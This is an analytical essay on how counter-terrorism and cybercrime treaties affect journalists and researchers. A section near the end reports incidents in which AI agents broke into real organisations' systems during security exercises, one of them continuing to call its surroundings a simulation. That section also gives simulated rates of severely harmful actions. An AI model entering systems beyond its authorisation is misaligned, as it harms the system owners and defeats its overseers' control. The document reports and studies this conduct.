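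Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 treated the "disruption" of a public service as terrorism if done for one of several listed purposes. It also punished "moral support". According to Human Rights Watch, the courts convicted only journalists of that offence. In January 2012 a federal court sentenced the newspaper journalists Reeyot Alemu and Woubshet Taye to 14 years in prison. The evidence against them was mainly online articles critical of the government and telephone conversations about peaceful protests. That June the same court convicted the blogger Eskinder Nega of offences that included conspiracy to commit terrorist acts and "encouragement of terrorism".

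These cases show how governments used the laws that followed Resolution 1373, but they do not show that the resolution made governments use them that way. Swaziland had a bombing attempt to respond to, and both countries had other ways to arrest opponents. A case in Jordan is also hard to attribute to the resolution. In September 2013 a military prosecutor jailed the editor and publisher of the website Jafra News over a YouTube video that supposedly insulted the brother of Qatar's ruler. According to Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2014), the charge came from an article of the ordinary penal code on relations with foreign states.

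Jordan then widened its terrorism law in 2014. Alkarama, a human rights group focused on Arab countries, argues that most of the "crimes" in the new law already existed and that what changed was the punishment, now at least five years in prison. It reports that in July 2015 a pro-Palestinian activist received a ten-year prison sentence for articles critical of Israel, on the basis of confessions obtained under torture.

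### What UN bodies found later

UN bodies became some of the resolution's strongest critics. The Human Rights Committee questioned Egypt's broad definition of terrorism within about a year of the vote. Navanethem Pillay, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in 2009 that 1373 had seriously damaged human rights, because "numerous" states had used it to pass laws that departed from binding human rights treaties. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found in 2012 that Ethiopia was holding Eskinder arbitrarily. Eskinder left prison in 2018, and Ethiopia replaced the 2009 law in 2020.

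The Council made some corrections. In 2003 it told states to respect human rights when fighting terrorism. In resolution 1566, adopted in 2004, it described terrorist acts much more narrowly, as crimes intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages in order to terrorise the public or force a government to act. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism recommended a similar definition to states. The committee's staff gained a human rights adviser in 2005, but the adviser could not advise the committee itself until 2006.

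By then many parliaments had already legislated, and the Council did not require them to amend their laws to match the narrower description. In 2014, after thousands of people had travelled to fight in Syria and Iraq, it ordered states to punish travel abroad for terrorism, again without a binding definition of the term. Human Rights Watch found that at least 47 countries had passed laws on such "foreign terrorist fighters" since 2013, the largest wave since the months after September 2001.

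### How an offence loses its qualifiers

The Council of Europe tried to define a tighter offence in its 2005 Convention on the Prevention of Terrorism, which requires states to punish "public provocation". This is a public message that is intended to incite a terrorist offence and causes a danger that someone will commit one. The message can qualify "whether or not directly advocating" such offences, so indirect incitement counts. But the convention defines "terrorist offence" by a list of treaties on specific acts such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing, and a separate article requires states to respect freedom of expression.

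Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 was meant to implement this article. Its offence of encouraging terrorism also covers speakers who are reckless about the effect on the public, whether or not the statement encourages anyone. It treats some glorification of terrorism as indirect encouragement. The offence thus drops both conditions that had limited public provocation. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee criticised it as broad and vague.

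Ethiopia's 2009 proclamation then copied much of the British wording. It set a penalty of ten to twenty years in prison for publishing a statement "likely to be understood" by some of the public as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. The drafters left out even the British requirement of intent or recklessness. Eskinder went to prison for offences that included "encouragement of terrorism". After two rounds of drafting, the offence had lost the demanding mental element it began with in Europe. The convention could not prevent this because it set only a minimum and Ethiopia was not a party.

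### The case for speech offences

Defenders of these provisions start from the harm that speech can do. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM named Tutsi and urged its listeners to kill them, and a UN tribunal later convicted its founder Ferdinand Nahimana of direct and public incitement to commit genocide. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires states to punish that crime. It is a content offence, but the words "direct" and "public" narrow it, as does the specific definition of genocide. If a state had to wait for the killing, the law would come too late to prevent it, and even Human Rights Watch accepts that governments may prosecute speech that incites a crime when nobody goes on to commit it.

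Defenders also point out that reservations let countries with strong free-speech traditions join a treaty without giving those traditions up. When the United States joined the covenant in 1992 and the racial discrimination convention in 1994, it refused any obligation to restrict speech that its constitution protects. In a 1923 declaration, Denmark had already limited a speech offence to what national law covered.

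The harm argument is convincing, but it supports offences like the one in the Genocide Convention far better than it supports bans on "moral support" or on spreading ideas. The argument from reservations is weaker, because a government enters a reservation to protect speech only if it wants to protect speech. Where it does not, its critics have only whatever protection the treaty's text gives them. States also could not enter reservations to resolution 1373.

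### What the most abused provisions had in common

| Text | Is the key term defined? | Must the speaker or actor intend the harm? | Is a link to violence required? | Could states opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene publications, 1923 | No | No | No | Yes, by declaration |
| Racial discrimination convention, Article 4 (spreading ideas) | No | No | No | Yes, by reservation |
| Covenant, Article 20(2) | No | Not stated; the Rabat test adds it | No; inciting discrimination or hostility is enough | Yes, by reservation |
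| Resolution 1373 | No | Only for financing | No | No |
| Protocol on racist material, 2003 | Yes, loosely | The act must be intentional | No | Yes, in part |
| Public provocation, 2005 | Yes, by a list of treaties | Yes | Yes, a danger of a terrorist offence | No special opt-out |
| Resolution 1624 | No | Not stated | Incitement to an undefined "terrorist act" | It did not order states to act |

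In the documented cases, the laws that followed resolution 1373 appear to have done the most damage to political speech. Human Rights Watch surveyed terrorism laws but not hate-speech laws, so its figures cannot show which kind of law was used against political speech more often. The difference in severity is clearer, since the Bombay booksellers paid fines of 20 rupees each, while Reeyot and Woubshet received 14-year prison sentences.

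An important reason for the difference is who can claim to be the victim. The lack of a definition does not explain it, since "obscene" and "hatred" are also undefined. A prosecutor charging racial hatred has to identify the target group. Many national laws treat terrorism as an offence against the state or public order, so the government that brings the charge can also present itself as the victim, and its critics are the obvious suspects. Resolution 1373 made this worse by demanding severe punishment for terrorism without requiring that the offence involve violence, and by creating a committee that checked whether states had done enough but not whether they had gone too far.

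Countries wrote very different laws under Security Council resolution 1373. Australia and Canada exempt protest and strikes that are not meant to kill, seriously injure or endanger people, and Human Rights Watch found that at least 15 governments had some protection for peaceful dissent. Sweden and Norway treat an act as terrorist only if it is already a crime under their other laws. The Security Council could have made either safeguard a requirement for every state in the resolution itself.

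## Hacking offences that turn on permission and intent

Terrorism laws caught journalists partly because terrorism had no agreed definition. The hacking offences in the cybercrime treaties define the forbidden conduct much more clearly, but most of that conduct is ordinary. System administrators routinely log in to other people's machines, delete files and record network traffic. These acts are crimes only if the person lacks permission and acts intentionally, so the risk to journalists and researchers depends on who can give permission and what counts as refusing it.

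### The five offences

Articles 2 to 6 of the Budapest Convention set out the hacking offences. Articles 7 to 11 of the Hanoi Convention repeat them with small changes, as the Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty* shows. All five offences require the person to act intentionally and "without right".

| Offence | Conduct | Other compulsory conditions | Conditions a state may add |
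|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Entering all or part of a system | None | Getting past security measures; intent to obtain data or another dishonest intent; a connection to another system |
| Illegal interception | Capturing data in transit | Use of technical means; a non-public transmission | Dishonest intent; a connection to another system |
| Data interference | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | None | Serious harm |
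| System interference | Hindering a system by entering, deleting or altering data | The hindering is serious | None |
| Misuse of devices | Making, selling, sharing or possessing hacking tools or passwords | Intent that someone use them for one of the other four offences; for tools, a design primarily for that purpose | A minimum number of items for possession (Budapest only) |

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* defines "access" broadly, so it can include opening a web page, though not sending someone an email. Visiting a public website is not a crime because the owner has implicitly consented to it. In the interception offence, "non-public" describes how information is communicated, not whether it is secret, so the offence can protect a pay-TV broadcast.

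Deleting a single file is enough for data interference unless the state requires serious harm. Under the Budapest Convention, a state must make a reservation to add that condition, while the Hanoi Convention lets it write the condition into its law. A person commits system interference only if they intend to hinder the system seriously. The Budapest drafters meant to cover programs that send a recipient enough email to block communication, but not ordinary spam. Protesters who flood a ministry's mailbox to shut it down could therefore commit the offence.

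The drafters argued at length about hacking tools, because security professionals and criminals often use the same ones. An offence limited to tools made exclusively for crime would have been almost impossible to prove. If the offence had covered every tool, only the owner's intent would have distinguished a criminal from a professional. They chose to cover tools designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence, which they expected to exclude most dual-use software. States can opt out of much of this offence, but they must still punish the sale and distribution of passwords.

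### Who decides what is "without right"

According to the Council of Europe's report, the meaning of "without right" depends on context. It can mean that no law, court, official, contract or owner's consent authorised the act, or that no recognised defence covers it. The offences do not cover officials acting under lawful government authority, for example to maintain public order. A security service that hacks a newspaper under a permissive national law therefore does not commit the offence of illegal access, although it may violate human rights law.

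The reference to contracts matters more for researchers because it allows a state to treat a breach of a website's terms of service as access without right. A company could then change what is criminal by rewriting its terms, without a vote in parliament.

Authorised testing is lawful because the tester has permission. Permission to access a system must come from its owner or another holder of rights in it, while permission to intercept communications can come from the people communicating. The Budapest Convention itself mentions authorised testing only in its article on misuse of devices. For its other offences, the exemption appears in the Explanatory Report. The Hanoi Convention refers approvingly to the "legitimate activities of security researchers", but in an article on prevention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo call this far from the exemption that researchers had sought. Neither treaty clearly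 protects a person who tests a system without permission.

### ARTICLE 19's objection

ARTICLE 19 objects that important protections in the Budapest Convention, such as the requirements of dishonest intent and serious harm, are optional. The organisation would keep at most the access and interception offences and make both requirements compulsory. It also fears that "authorised testing" does not cover some of the things activists and digital rights researchers need to do.

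The Explanatory Report answers the first point by arguing that intrusion is dangerous in itself, because it can expose passwords and secrets, leave the owner with costly repairs and encourage worse crimes. It presents the optional conditions as flexibility for governments that judge the danger differently. This explains why some states wanted a broad offence, but not why the broad version had to be the default. The drafters could have required dishonest intent by default and let states opt out.

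The exemption covers slightly more testing than ARTICLE 19 suggests. It protects anyone who makes or holds a tool for a purpose other than committing one of the offences, and gives authorised testing only as an example. A researcher who builds a program to examine her own phone is protected. But if she plans to use it on a company's server without asking, she may be planning illegal access, and the exemption no longer covers her. ARTICLE 19 is therefore right about researchers who test systems without permission, who need protection most.

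Two American defence lawyers cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo say the equivalent Hanoi offences lack any meaningful intent requirement. They also worry that the phrase "dishonest or criminal intent" could help governments target journalists. The first complaint is fair if it means that a person can commit the offences without a bad motive. The second is weaker, because the phrase belongs to an optional condition that a government wanting to prosecute journalists can leave out.

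### Van Buren and the limits of permission

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. It covers at least every computer connected to the internet. American courts have spent years interpreting those two phrases.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. In an FBI sting, a man offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in the police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

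Under the act, people exceed authorised access if they use permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances in which the person obtained the information. On that reading, an employee who may open a folder to prepare for a meeting commits a crime by opening it to write a job application. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to obtaining the information by computer. On his reading, the employee's reason for opening the folder is irrelevant, and the crime is opening a folder that is off limits.

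The court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it. It warned that the government's reading would turn "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals, because employers commonly ban personal use of work computers. Justice Thomas, in dissent, relied on property law, where permission usually depends on the circumstances. For example, a valet may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

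Researchers outside the United States gain little from the ruling. The court relied on the text and structure of an American statute, above all on the word "so", which has no equivalent in the treaty offences. A party to either convention could still adopt the reading the court rejected.

Even American researchers cannot be sure what the law permits. The U.S. Supreme Court declined in a footnote to say whether only technical barriers can close a "gate" or whether contracts and policies can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes continuing uncertainty about terms of service and cease-and-desist letters. It nevertheless finds less cause for concern than before, because the court's reasoning suggests a narrow reading of "gate". Another footnote supports this view by linking authorisation to whether a user's credentials allow access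 to the system.

### A journalist and a found password

Tim Burke, an independent journalist in Florida, published unaired Fox News footage, including antisemitic remarks by the musician Ye. *Fox News leaker seeks permanent end to wiretap case* (Keys, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Burke and another man of searching the internet for passwords to media companies' systems. One login gave Burke access to a service from which he recorded raw video. The FBI raided his home and office in May 2023. In February 2024, prosecutors charged him with 14 counts of conspiracy, hacking and wiretapping (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Florida journalist indicted on allegations of conspiracy, computer fraud, wiretapping*).

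Burke's lawyers admit that he used the password and recorded the footage. They argue that this was journalism and that anyone who guessed a video feed's address could have watched it, much like an unlisted YouTube video. The prosecutors reply that the passwords were not his to use. In the treaties' terms, the two sides disagree about whether the access was "without right" and whether the transmissions were "non-public".

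The judge at first refused to dismiss the wiretapping counts, but the *U.S. v. Burke Order granting motion to dismiss* (2025) later dismissed them. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had filed a brief in the case, explains that the judge required the government to prove that the communication was not readily accessible to the public, so the defendant does not have to raise its accessibility as a defence. The judge noted that otherwise the authorities could use weak allegations of wiretapping to obtain search warrants.

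Treaty drafters should pay more attention to the burden of proof. The Council of Europe's report lets states decide how to write the exceptions to "without right" into their law. A state could therefore make permission a defence and require a journalist to prove it after the police have taken the newsroom's computers. Such a seizure can last for years. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ drops appeal of wiretapping counts against journalist Tim Burke* (2026) reports that the government seized dozens of items from Burke and that the FBI still had many of them more than three years later.

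The case is ongoing. The Justice Department dropped its appeal in September 2026, but on 8 October a grand jury issued a new 13-count indictment, which now alleges that the feeds were not readily accessible to the public. In November, Burke's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the wiretapping counts permanently. The hacking counts have remained in place throughout the case.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the hacking law "vague, ambiguous". That description fits the dispute over unlisted video addresses better than the dispute over the password, since most people would expect to get into trouble for using someone else's login. The law's breadth is a more serious defect, because it has no exception for reporting in the public interest. Congress passed the law 15 years before the Budapest Convention, so the treaties did not cause this defect, but neither treaty requires such an exception.

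### Testing AI models without consent

Many AI companies restrict outside testing in their terms of service. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposed researchers to account bans or legal action. When asked about legal risks in interviews published in Lawfare, researchers mentioned terms of service most often, followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

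Whether uninvited testing amounts to illegal access depends on the method. A researcher who downloads an openly released model and attacks it on her own computer does not enter anyone else's system. If she uses an ordinary account to get dangerous answers from a company's chatbot, she is using access that the company gave her. After *Van Buren*, this is probably lawful in the United States, unless courts decide that violating terms of service can make such access unauthorized. It could be a crime in a country where contractual limits determine what access is authorized. Her position is weaker if the company bans her and she opens a new account under another name. If she exploits a flaw to read other customers' conversations, she has entered a part of the system that was closed to her and has probably committed illegal access in most countries.

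Protection for security research may not help her. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* points out that AI testers also look for discrimination, inaccuracy and harmful answers, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. HackerOne, which connects companies with hackers who report security flaws, had asked the US Copyright Office to widen an exception to the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers the outcome a partial win because the office clarified the law but did not grant an exemption. It adds that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour, a rule that shields researchers who meet set conditions.

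More than 350 researchers and advocates called for such a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing flaws, and would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, has urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

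Industry has since produced a voluntary version. HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It extends a framework for security research that the company introduced in 2022, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). Companies that adopt it authorise the testing, so the access is no longer "without right". This protects researchers better than a promise not to sue, which does not bind prosecutors. However, a company with something to hide can decline to join.

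### When an AI agent breaks in

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can enter a computer that nobody told it to enter. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described in September 2026 four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Their instructions also did not specify which systems the exercise included.

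The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Another stopped when it realised its mistake. A third kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic first reported that the models believed they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

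The owners had not agreed to the access, so it was without right. Finding a person who intended it is much harder. No country's criminal courts can try a model, so even knowing exactly what Claude believed would not establish the mental element. The staff who ran the exercises wanted the models to break into a practice target and, according to Anthropic, connected them to the internet by mistake. Whoever misconfigured the environment may have been careless, but the offence requires intent. On these facts, probably nobody committed illegal access as the treaties define it.

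Corporate liability does not obviously fill the gap. Critics cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo object that the Hanoi Convention's article on companies has no express intent requirement, but the article covers participation in the convention's offences, and illegal access still has to be intentional.

The answer could change once an operator knows the risk. Anthropic later recreated one type of exercise in a simulation, where the model from the most serious incident was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a developer has figures like these and still gives a similar model a live connection and few limits, it can hardly claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable.

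Countries disagree on whether a person who foresees a result and accepts it has acted intentionally. In Germany and many other civil-law countries, this can count as intent. English law usually calls it recklessness, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The Budapest Convention leaves the question to national law, so the same company could be guilty in one country but not in another for the same break-in.

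The question is harder to answer when testers deliberately connect a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, intentionally gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A court would still have to decide whether the testers expected or accepted the intrusion.

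Ordinary users face a different risk, because a prosecutor may infer intent from a vague instruction. Suppose a journalist asks an agent to find everything a ministry has published about a contract, and the agent guesses the address of a folder that the ministry had not meant to make public. The agent may record in its log that the folder looked restricted. Even if the journalist never read the log, a hostile prosecutor could present it as proof that she knew.

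## The UN Cybercrime Convention and crimes defined by national law

The negotiators of the Hanoi Convention took most of its hacking offences from the Budapest Convention. They argued much harder over crimes of speech and kept nearly all of them out of the treaty's final list of offences. But the treaty also obliges states to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", and each country defines those crimes in its own law.

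### Russia's drafts and China's proposal

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. According to Meduza, Russia announced a replacement in July 2016 at a St Petersburg forum that the FSB, its domestic security service, held for the heads of foreign agencies. Russia sent the UN a full text with its *Letter dated 11 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative* (2017).

This first text, the *Draft United Nations Convention on Cooperation in Combating Information Crimes*, has thirteen articles on offences. Most deal with hacking, theft, spam and similar conduct, and none concerns extremism. The danger for journalists was Article 16, which would have made it a crime to publish another country's state secrets online if they carried secrecy markings. A newspaper that put a leaked foreign document on its website would have committed a crime at home, and the foreign government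 would have decided what was secret.

Russia's *United Nations Convention on Countering the Use of Information and Communications Technologies* (2021) went much further, with 23 offences by the usual count. These included online calls for "subversive or armed activities" to overthrow another state's government, the "justification" of terrorism, and extremism. The extremism article covered material calling for unlawful acts motivated by "political, ideological, social, racial, ethnic, or religious hatred or enmity". The acts did not have to be violent, so a post urging people to join a banned march against a government they detest might have qualified. The article also covered anyone who gave access to such material. Unlike the articles on drugs and weapons, it did not require intent.

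Each state could have chosen to treat extremism as a crime or as some "other unlawful act", such as an administrative offence, but the terrorism article offered no such choice. The 2021 draft defined hacking more narrowly than the adopted treaty does, because it covered unauthorised access only if it led to the copying, blocking, alteration or destruction of information.

ARTICLE 19's *Russia proposed UN cybercrime convention must uphold free speech* objects to ten of the draft's articles because the conduct they cover does not depend on digital technology. That is a good reason to leave arms trafficking out of a cybercrime treaty, but it does not make arms trafficking a free-speech problem. ARTICLE 19 also describes one offence as the misleading use of digital data, but the offence covered only harmful data that a user could mistake for data they already knew and trusted. A similar article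 in the first draft was headed "Phishing-related offences". ARTICLE 19's objection to the extremism and terrorism articles is much stronger.

Russia defended those articles in a *Concept Note*, arguing that most domestic terrorism cases involve the internet in some way. It also argued that many developing countries lack suitable laws and have to prosecute terrorists under provisions written for other crimes. If so, those countries need well-defined offences, but Russia's draft did not define terrorism or extremism.

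China proposed a further content offence during the talks in Vienna in January 2023. It would have covered intentionally spreading false information, for example about disasters, that could result in serious social disorder. The offence required intent, but the disorder only had to be possible. A resident who overstated the death toll of a flood could have been at risk. So could a resident who gave an accurate figure that contradicted the official count, if the courts treated the official count as true.

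Western governments and human rights organisations pressed for a shorter list, and the committee's chair eventually adopted a "narrowly defined criminal law instrument", as the UN Ad Hoc Committee's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024) describe it. The text left out China's offence and eleven from Russia's draft. At the last session, Russia (2024) complained that the text still omitted the most dangerous crimes, above all terrorist and extremist ones, but it obtained a commitment to negotiate the supplementary protocol.

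### Iran's seven votes

On 8 August 2024 the chair, the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, asked the committee to approve the treaty by consensus. Iran objected and forced seven votes on deleting parts of the text. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists the votes by country.

Three of the votes concerned human rights:

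- Article 6(2), which rules out any reading of the treaty that permits the suppression of human rights: 23 states voted to delete it and 102 to keep it.
- Article 24, on safeguards for police powers: 11 to delete, 110 to keep.
- Article 40(22), which lets states refuse to help with political persecution: 25 to delete, 109 to keep.

Russia voted for all three deletions. India voted to delete the first and third provisions but to keep Article 24. China abstained on the first and voted to delete the third.

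Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's figure of about twenty supporters fits these three votes. The other four votes concerned qualifiers in the offences on child abuse material and intimate images, and Iran's side received the support of between 34 and 51 countries. Many governments that would not vote against human rights in general were willing to remove a particular protection from a sexual offence. After losing all seven votes, Iran let the committee approve the whole text without a vote.

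### The offences that remained

The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has eleven offences. Five are the hacking offences in Articles 7 to 11. The others are forgery, theft or fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering.

Most of these offences have firm qualifiers. Forgery means tampering with data so that others will treat it as authentic for legal purposes, and a state may also require an intent to defraud. Fraud requires a loss of property and a dishonest intent to gain from it, so a fake video that persuades an accountant to transfer money is fraud under the treaty, but one that only embarrasses a minister is not. Negotiators allowed the phrase "criminal intent" in several other articles but left it out of the fraud article because it might have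 widened the offence unintentionally, according to the UN Ad Hoc Committee's notes. Grooming requires the purpose of committing a sexual offence against a child. Laundering requires knowledge that the property came from crime, and an agreed note limits it to the proceeds of the treaty's other offences.

Article 4 requires states that have joined other UN treaties to make sure that crimes under those treaties are also punishable when people commit them online. The article specifies that this does not create offences under the Hanoi Convention, so the Convention's list of offences stays closed.

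### Child abuse material and intimate images

Article 14 covers producing, sharing, seeking out and possessing sexual material that depicts anyone under 18. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it does not let states lower the age to 16. The chair argued that if one country set a lower limit, websites there could host such images of 16- and 17-year-olds for the whole world, and that country would have no duty to help foreign police.

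The person must act intentionally and "without right". Several governments wanted to delete the second condition because they thought nobody could have a right to such material. Most wanted to keep it to protect police investigators and people with scientific, medical or artistic reasons. Governments voted 98 to 44 to keep it.

The remaining exceptions are optional:

- A state may limit the offence to material showing an existing person. Without this limit, the offence can cover AI-generated images of children who do not exist.
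- It may limit the offence to visual material. Written and audio material is outside the compulsory definition anyway, but a state may include it, and could then use the offence against a novelist.
- It may exempt children who make images of themselves.
- It may exempt images that the people involved make by consent and keep strictly private, provided the sexual conduct is legal under national law. This would not protect a gay couple aged 17 in a country that punishes homosexuality.

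The UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child says that states should not prosecute children for sexual images of themselves that they keep or share consensually for their own private use. According to the chair's notes, existing treaties on children's rights require such exceptions. The Hanoi Convention allows these exceptions but does not require them, so a government can prosecute a teenager for a private photograph without violating the convention's article on such images.

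Article 16, on intimate images, has more compulsory limits. The image must be a sexual recording of an adult that was private when it was made. The person shown must still have a reasonable expectation of privacy when it is shared, and must not have consented to the sharing. A state may also require an intent to cause harm. Because the article refers to a "visual recording" that was private "at the time of the recording", it probably does not cover a sexual image made by AI from an ordinary photograph. A country that wants to punish such fakes will probably need an additional offence.

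During the talks, some governments wanted Article 16 to protect public morals instead of privacy, and proposed removing "non-consensual" from its title. They failed, but the final article lets states take "other measures" on related matters if these are consistent with their international obligations. A government could cite that clause to defend a ban on consensual pornography, though the treaty does not require one.

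### Any crime with a four-year maximum

Article 2 defines a serious crime as conduct "punishable by a maximum deprivation of liberty of at least four years" or a heavier penalty. The definition does not mention computers, violence or any other feature of the conduct. An offence qualifies based on the maximum penalty set by law, even if judges never impose it.

The wording comes from the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime of 2000, where it is less harmful. That treaty generally applies to a serious crime only if the crime crosses borders and involves an organised criminal group seeking a material benefit. These conditions exclude most political conduct, according to the chair's notes. The Hanoi Convention kept the four-year threshold but dropped both conditions.

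The term "serious crime" matters most in the chapter on international cooperation. Article 35 requires parties to cooperate in collecting and sharing electronic evidence of any serious crime, and Article 40 requires "the widest measure" of legal assistance for that purpose. Articles 41 to 46 set out the methods, which range from a contact point that must be available day and night to the interception of messages. These duties can apply to a murder planned face to face, if the evidence is on a phone, or to insulting a president, if national law allows a sentence of four years.

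In domestic investigations, Article 23 requires states to apply the treaty's powers to every crime committed with a computer and to electronic evidence of any crime, however minor. The exception is the power to intercept the content of messages, which Article 30 limits to serious offences that each state selects.

The treaty does not specify whose law must set the four-year maximum. It is more naturally read as meaning the law of the requesting country, since that country's courts will try the case. Meduza assumes that both countries must treat the act as serious, but the text does not support this, because the article on dual criminality requires only that the conduct be a crime in both.

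The treaty's extradition article is stricter. It covers only the eleven listed offences and normally requires that the offence be punishable in both countries. The treaty's rules on confiscating the proceeds of crime are also limited to the listed offences.

### The safeguards

The human rights provisions that survived Iran's votes differ in how much they demand.

| Provision | What it provides | Duty or option? |
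|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | States carry out the treaty in line with their human rights obligations | Duty, but limited to obligations the state already has |
| Article 6(2) | Nobody may read the treaty as permitting the suppression of rights such as free expression | Binding rule of interpretation |
| Article 24(1) | Investigative powers must protect human rights and be proportionate | Duty |
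| Article 24(2) | Independent review, an effective remedy and limits on each power | Duty only "as appropriate" and under national law |
| Article 36 | States send personal data only as their own law and international obligations allow | Duty, but as weak as the law behind it |
| Article 40(8) | A state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law | Option; it may also choose to help |
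| Article 40(21) | A state may refuse to protect its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or because its law forbids the step requested | Option |
| Article 40(22) | A state need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or similar reasons | Option |

Article 6(2) does not remove any offence from the definition of serious crime. The UN Ad Hoc Committee's notes go further than its wording supports when they argue that it excludes politically motivated conduct, so that political offences would "de facto" fall outside the treaty. The notes give this as a reason for not including a separate exception for such offences. A government that punishes criticism of the president will usually say that it is protecting public order and suppressing nobody's rights. The official who receives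 its request then has to decide whether that is true.

Article 40(22) is more useful to that official because it names political opinions. It allows a state to refuse cooperation but does not require it to. Human rights treaties may require refusal, however, and Article 6(1) obliges states to respect those treaties. A country with independent courts and strong human rights obligations may therefore have to refuse. Two governments that both jail critics would probably never use Article 40(22) to refuse each other's requests.

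If two states already have a treaty on legal assistance, its provisions normally replace the corresponding ones in Article 40, including those on refusal. Article 40(22) should still apply because it is worded as a limit on the whole convention, but lawyers could dispute this.

### Two requests about one critic

Suppose States A and B both make it a crime to insult the president, with a maximum sentence of five years in A and three in B. A writer living abroad mocks both presidents, and both governments ask State C for emails that a company there stores. All three states have joined the convention, none has another legal assistance treaty with the others, and C has made no reservations.

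A's offence is a serious crime, so C must deal with A's request under the treaty. B's offence is not, so C can ignore B's request without giving a reason. B's parliament then raises the maximum sentence to four years.

| Article | B's request at three years | B's request at four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2, definition | Not a serious crime | A serious crime, like A's |
| 35, cooperation | No duty | C must cooperate on electronic evidence |
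| 40(1), legal assistance | No duty | C owes "the widest measure" of help, subject to the grounds for refusal |
| 41, contact point | No duty to respond | C's contact point must be available at any hour, and its tasks include helping to locate suspects |
| 42, preserving data | No duty | C must have the emails preserved for at least 60 days, even if insulting a president is legal in C |
| 44, stored data | No duty | B can ask C to search for, seize and disclose the emails |
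| 45 and 46, live surveillance | No duty | C must try to help collect traffic data and intercept messages, within the limits of its own law |
| 37, extradition | No duty | No change |

Most importantly, C now needs a reason to refuse. It can refuse to disclose the emails if insulting a president is not a crime in C, or if it believes that B wants to punish a political opinion. In either case it must give B its reason, and before refusing on some grounds, such as national security, it must consult B.

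A preservation request is harder to refuse. C cannot object that the conduct is legal in C, because it did not reserve that right when it joined. It would have to rely on the clause about political opinions, on its essential interests or on a rule of its own law that forbids the preservation. B can also require C to keep the request confidential, so the writer may not find out in time to challenge it.

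B's amendment should not affect posts the writer published before it took effect. Under the principle of legality, a court in B could not apply the heavier maximum to those posts, so C could reasonably treat them as a three-year offence. For anything the writer publishes afterwards, B has brought its request within the treaty by raising one maximum sentence in its penal code, without needing any other country's consent.

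The result depends mainly on C. If C protects political satire, it will probably refuse both requests. If C also punishes insults to its president, even with a maximum sentence of six months, it can accept that the conduct is a crime in both countries and hand over the emails. A government friendly to B might have handed them over without the treaty, since an agreed note on Article 35 confirms that states may cooperate by other means. The treaty probably makes the most difference in countries between these extremes, where an overworked official receives a request that cites a binding convention and describes the offence in neutral terms.

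### The dispute over the treaty

During the negotiations, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged governments to reject the treaty unless its scope was narrowed and its human rights protections were strengthened. In October 2025, shortly before the signing ceremony in Hanoi, a coalition of rights groups issued a joint statement asking governments not to sign. The coalition's main complaint was that the treaty requires broad surveillance powers and cooperation on crimes that may have nothing to do with computers, while its safeguards depend heavily on national law.

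Technology companies made some of the same objections. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance whose members include Microsoft and Meta, called the convention a "surveillance treaty". Companies also have their own reasons to worry, because states must be able to order internet providers to help with live surveillance and keep it secret. Under Article 28, states must also be able to order anyone who knows how a computer system works to give the information needed for a search. The order must be reasonable, but states could address it to a visiting engineer.

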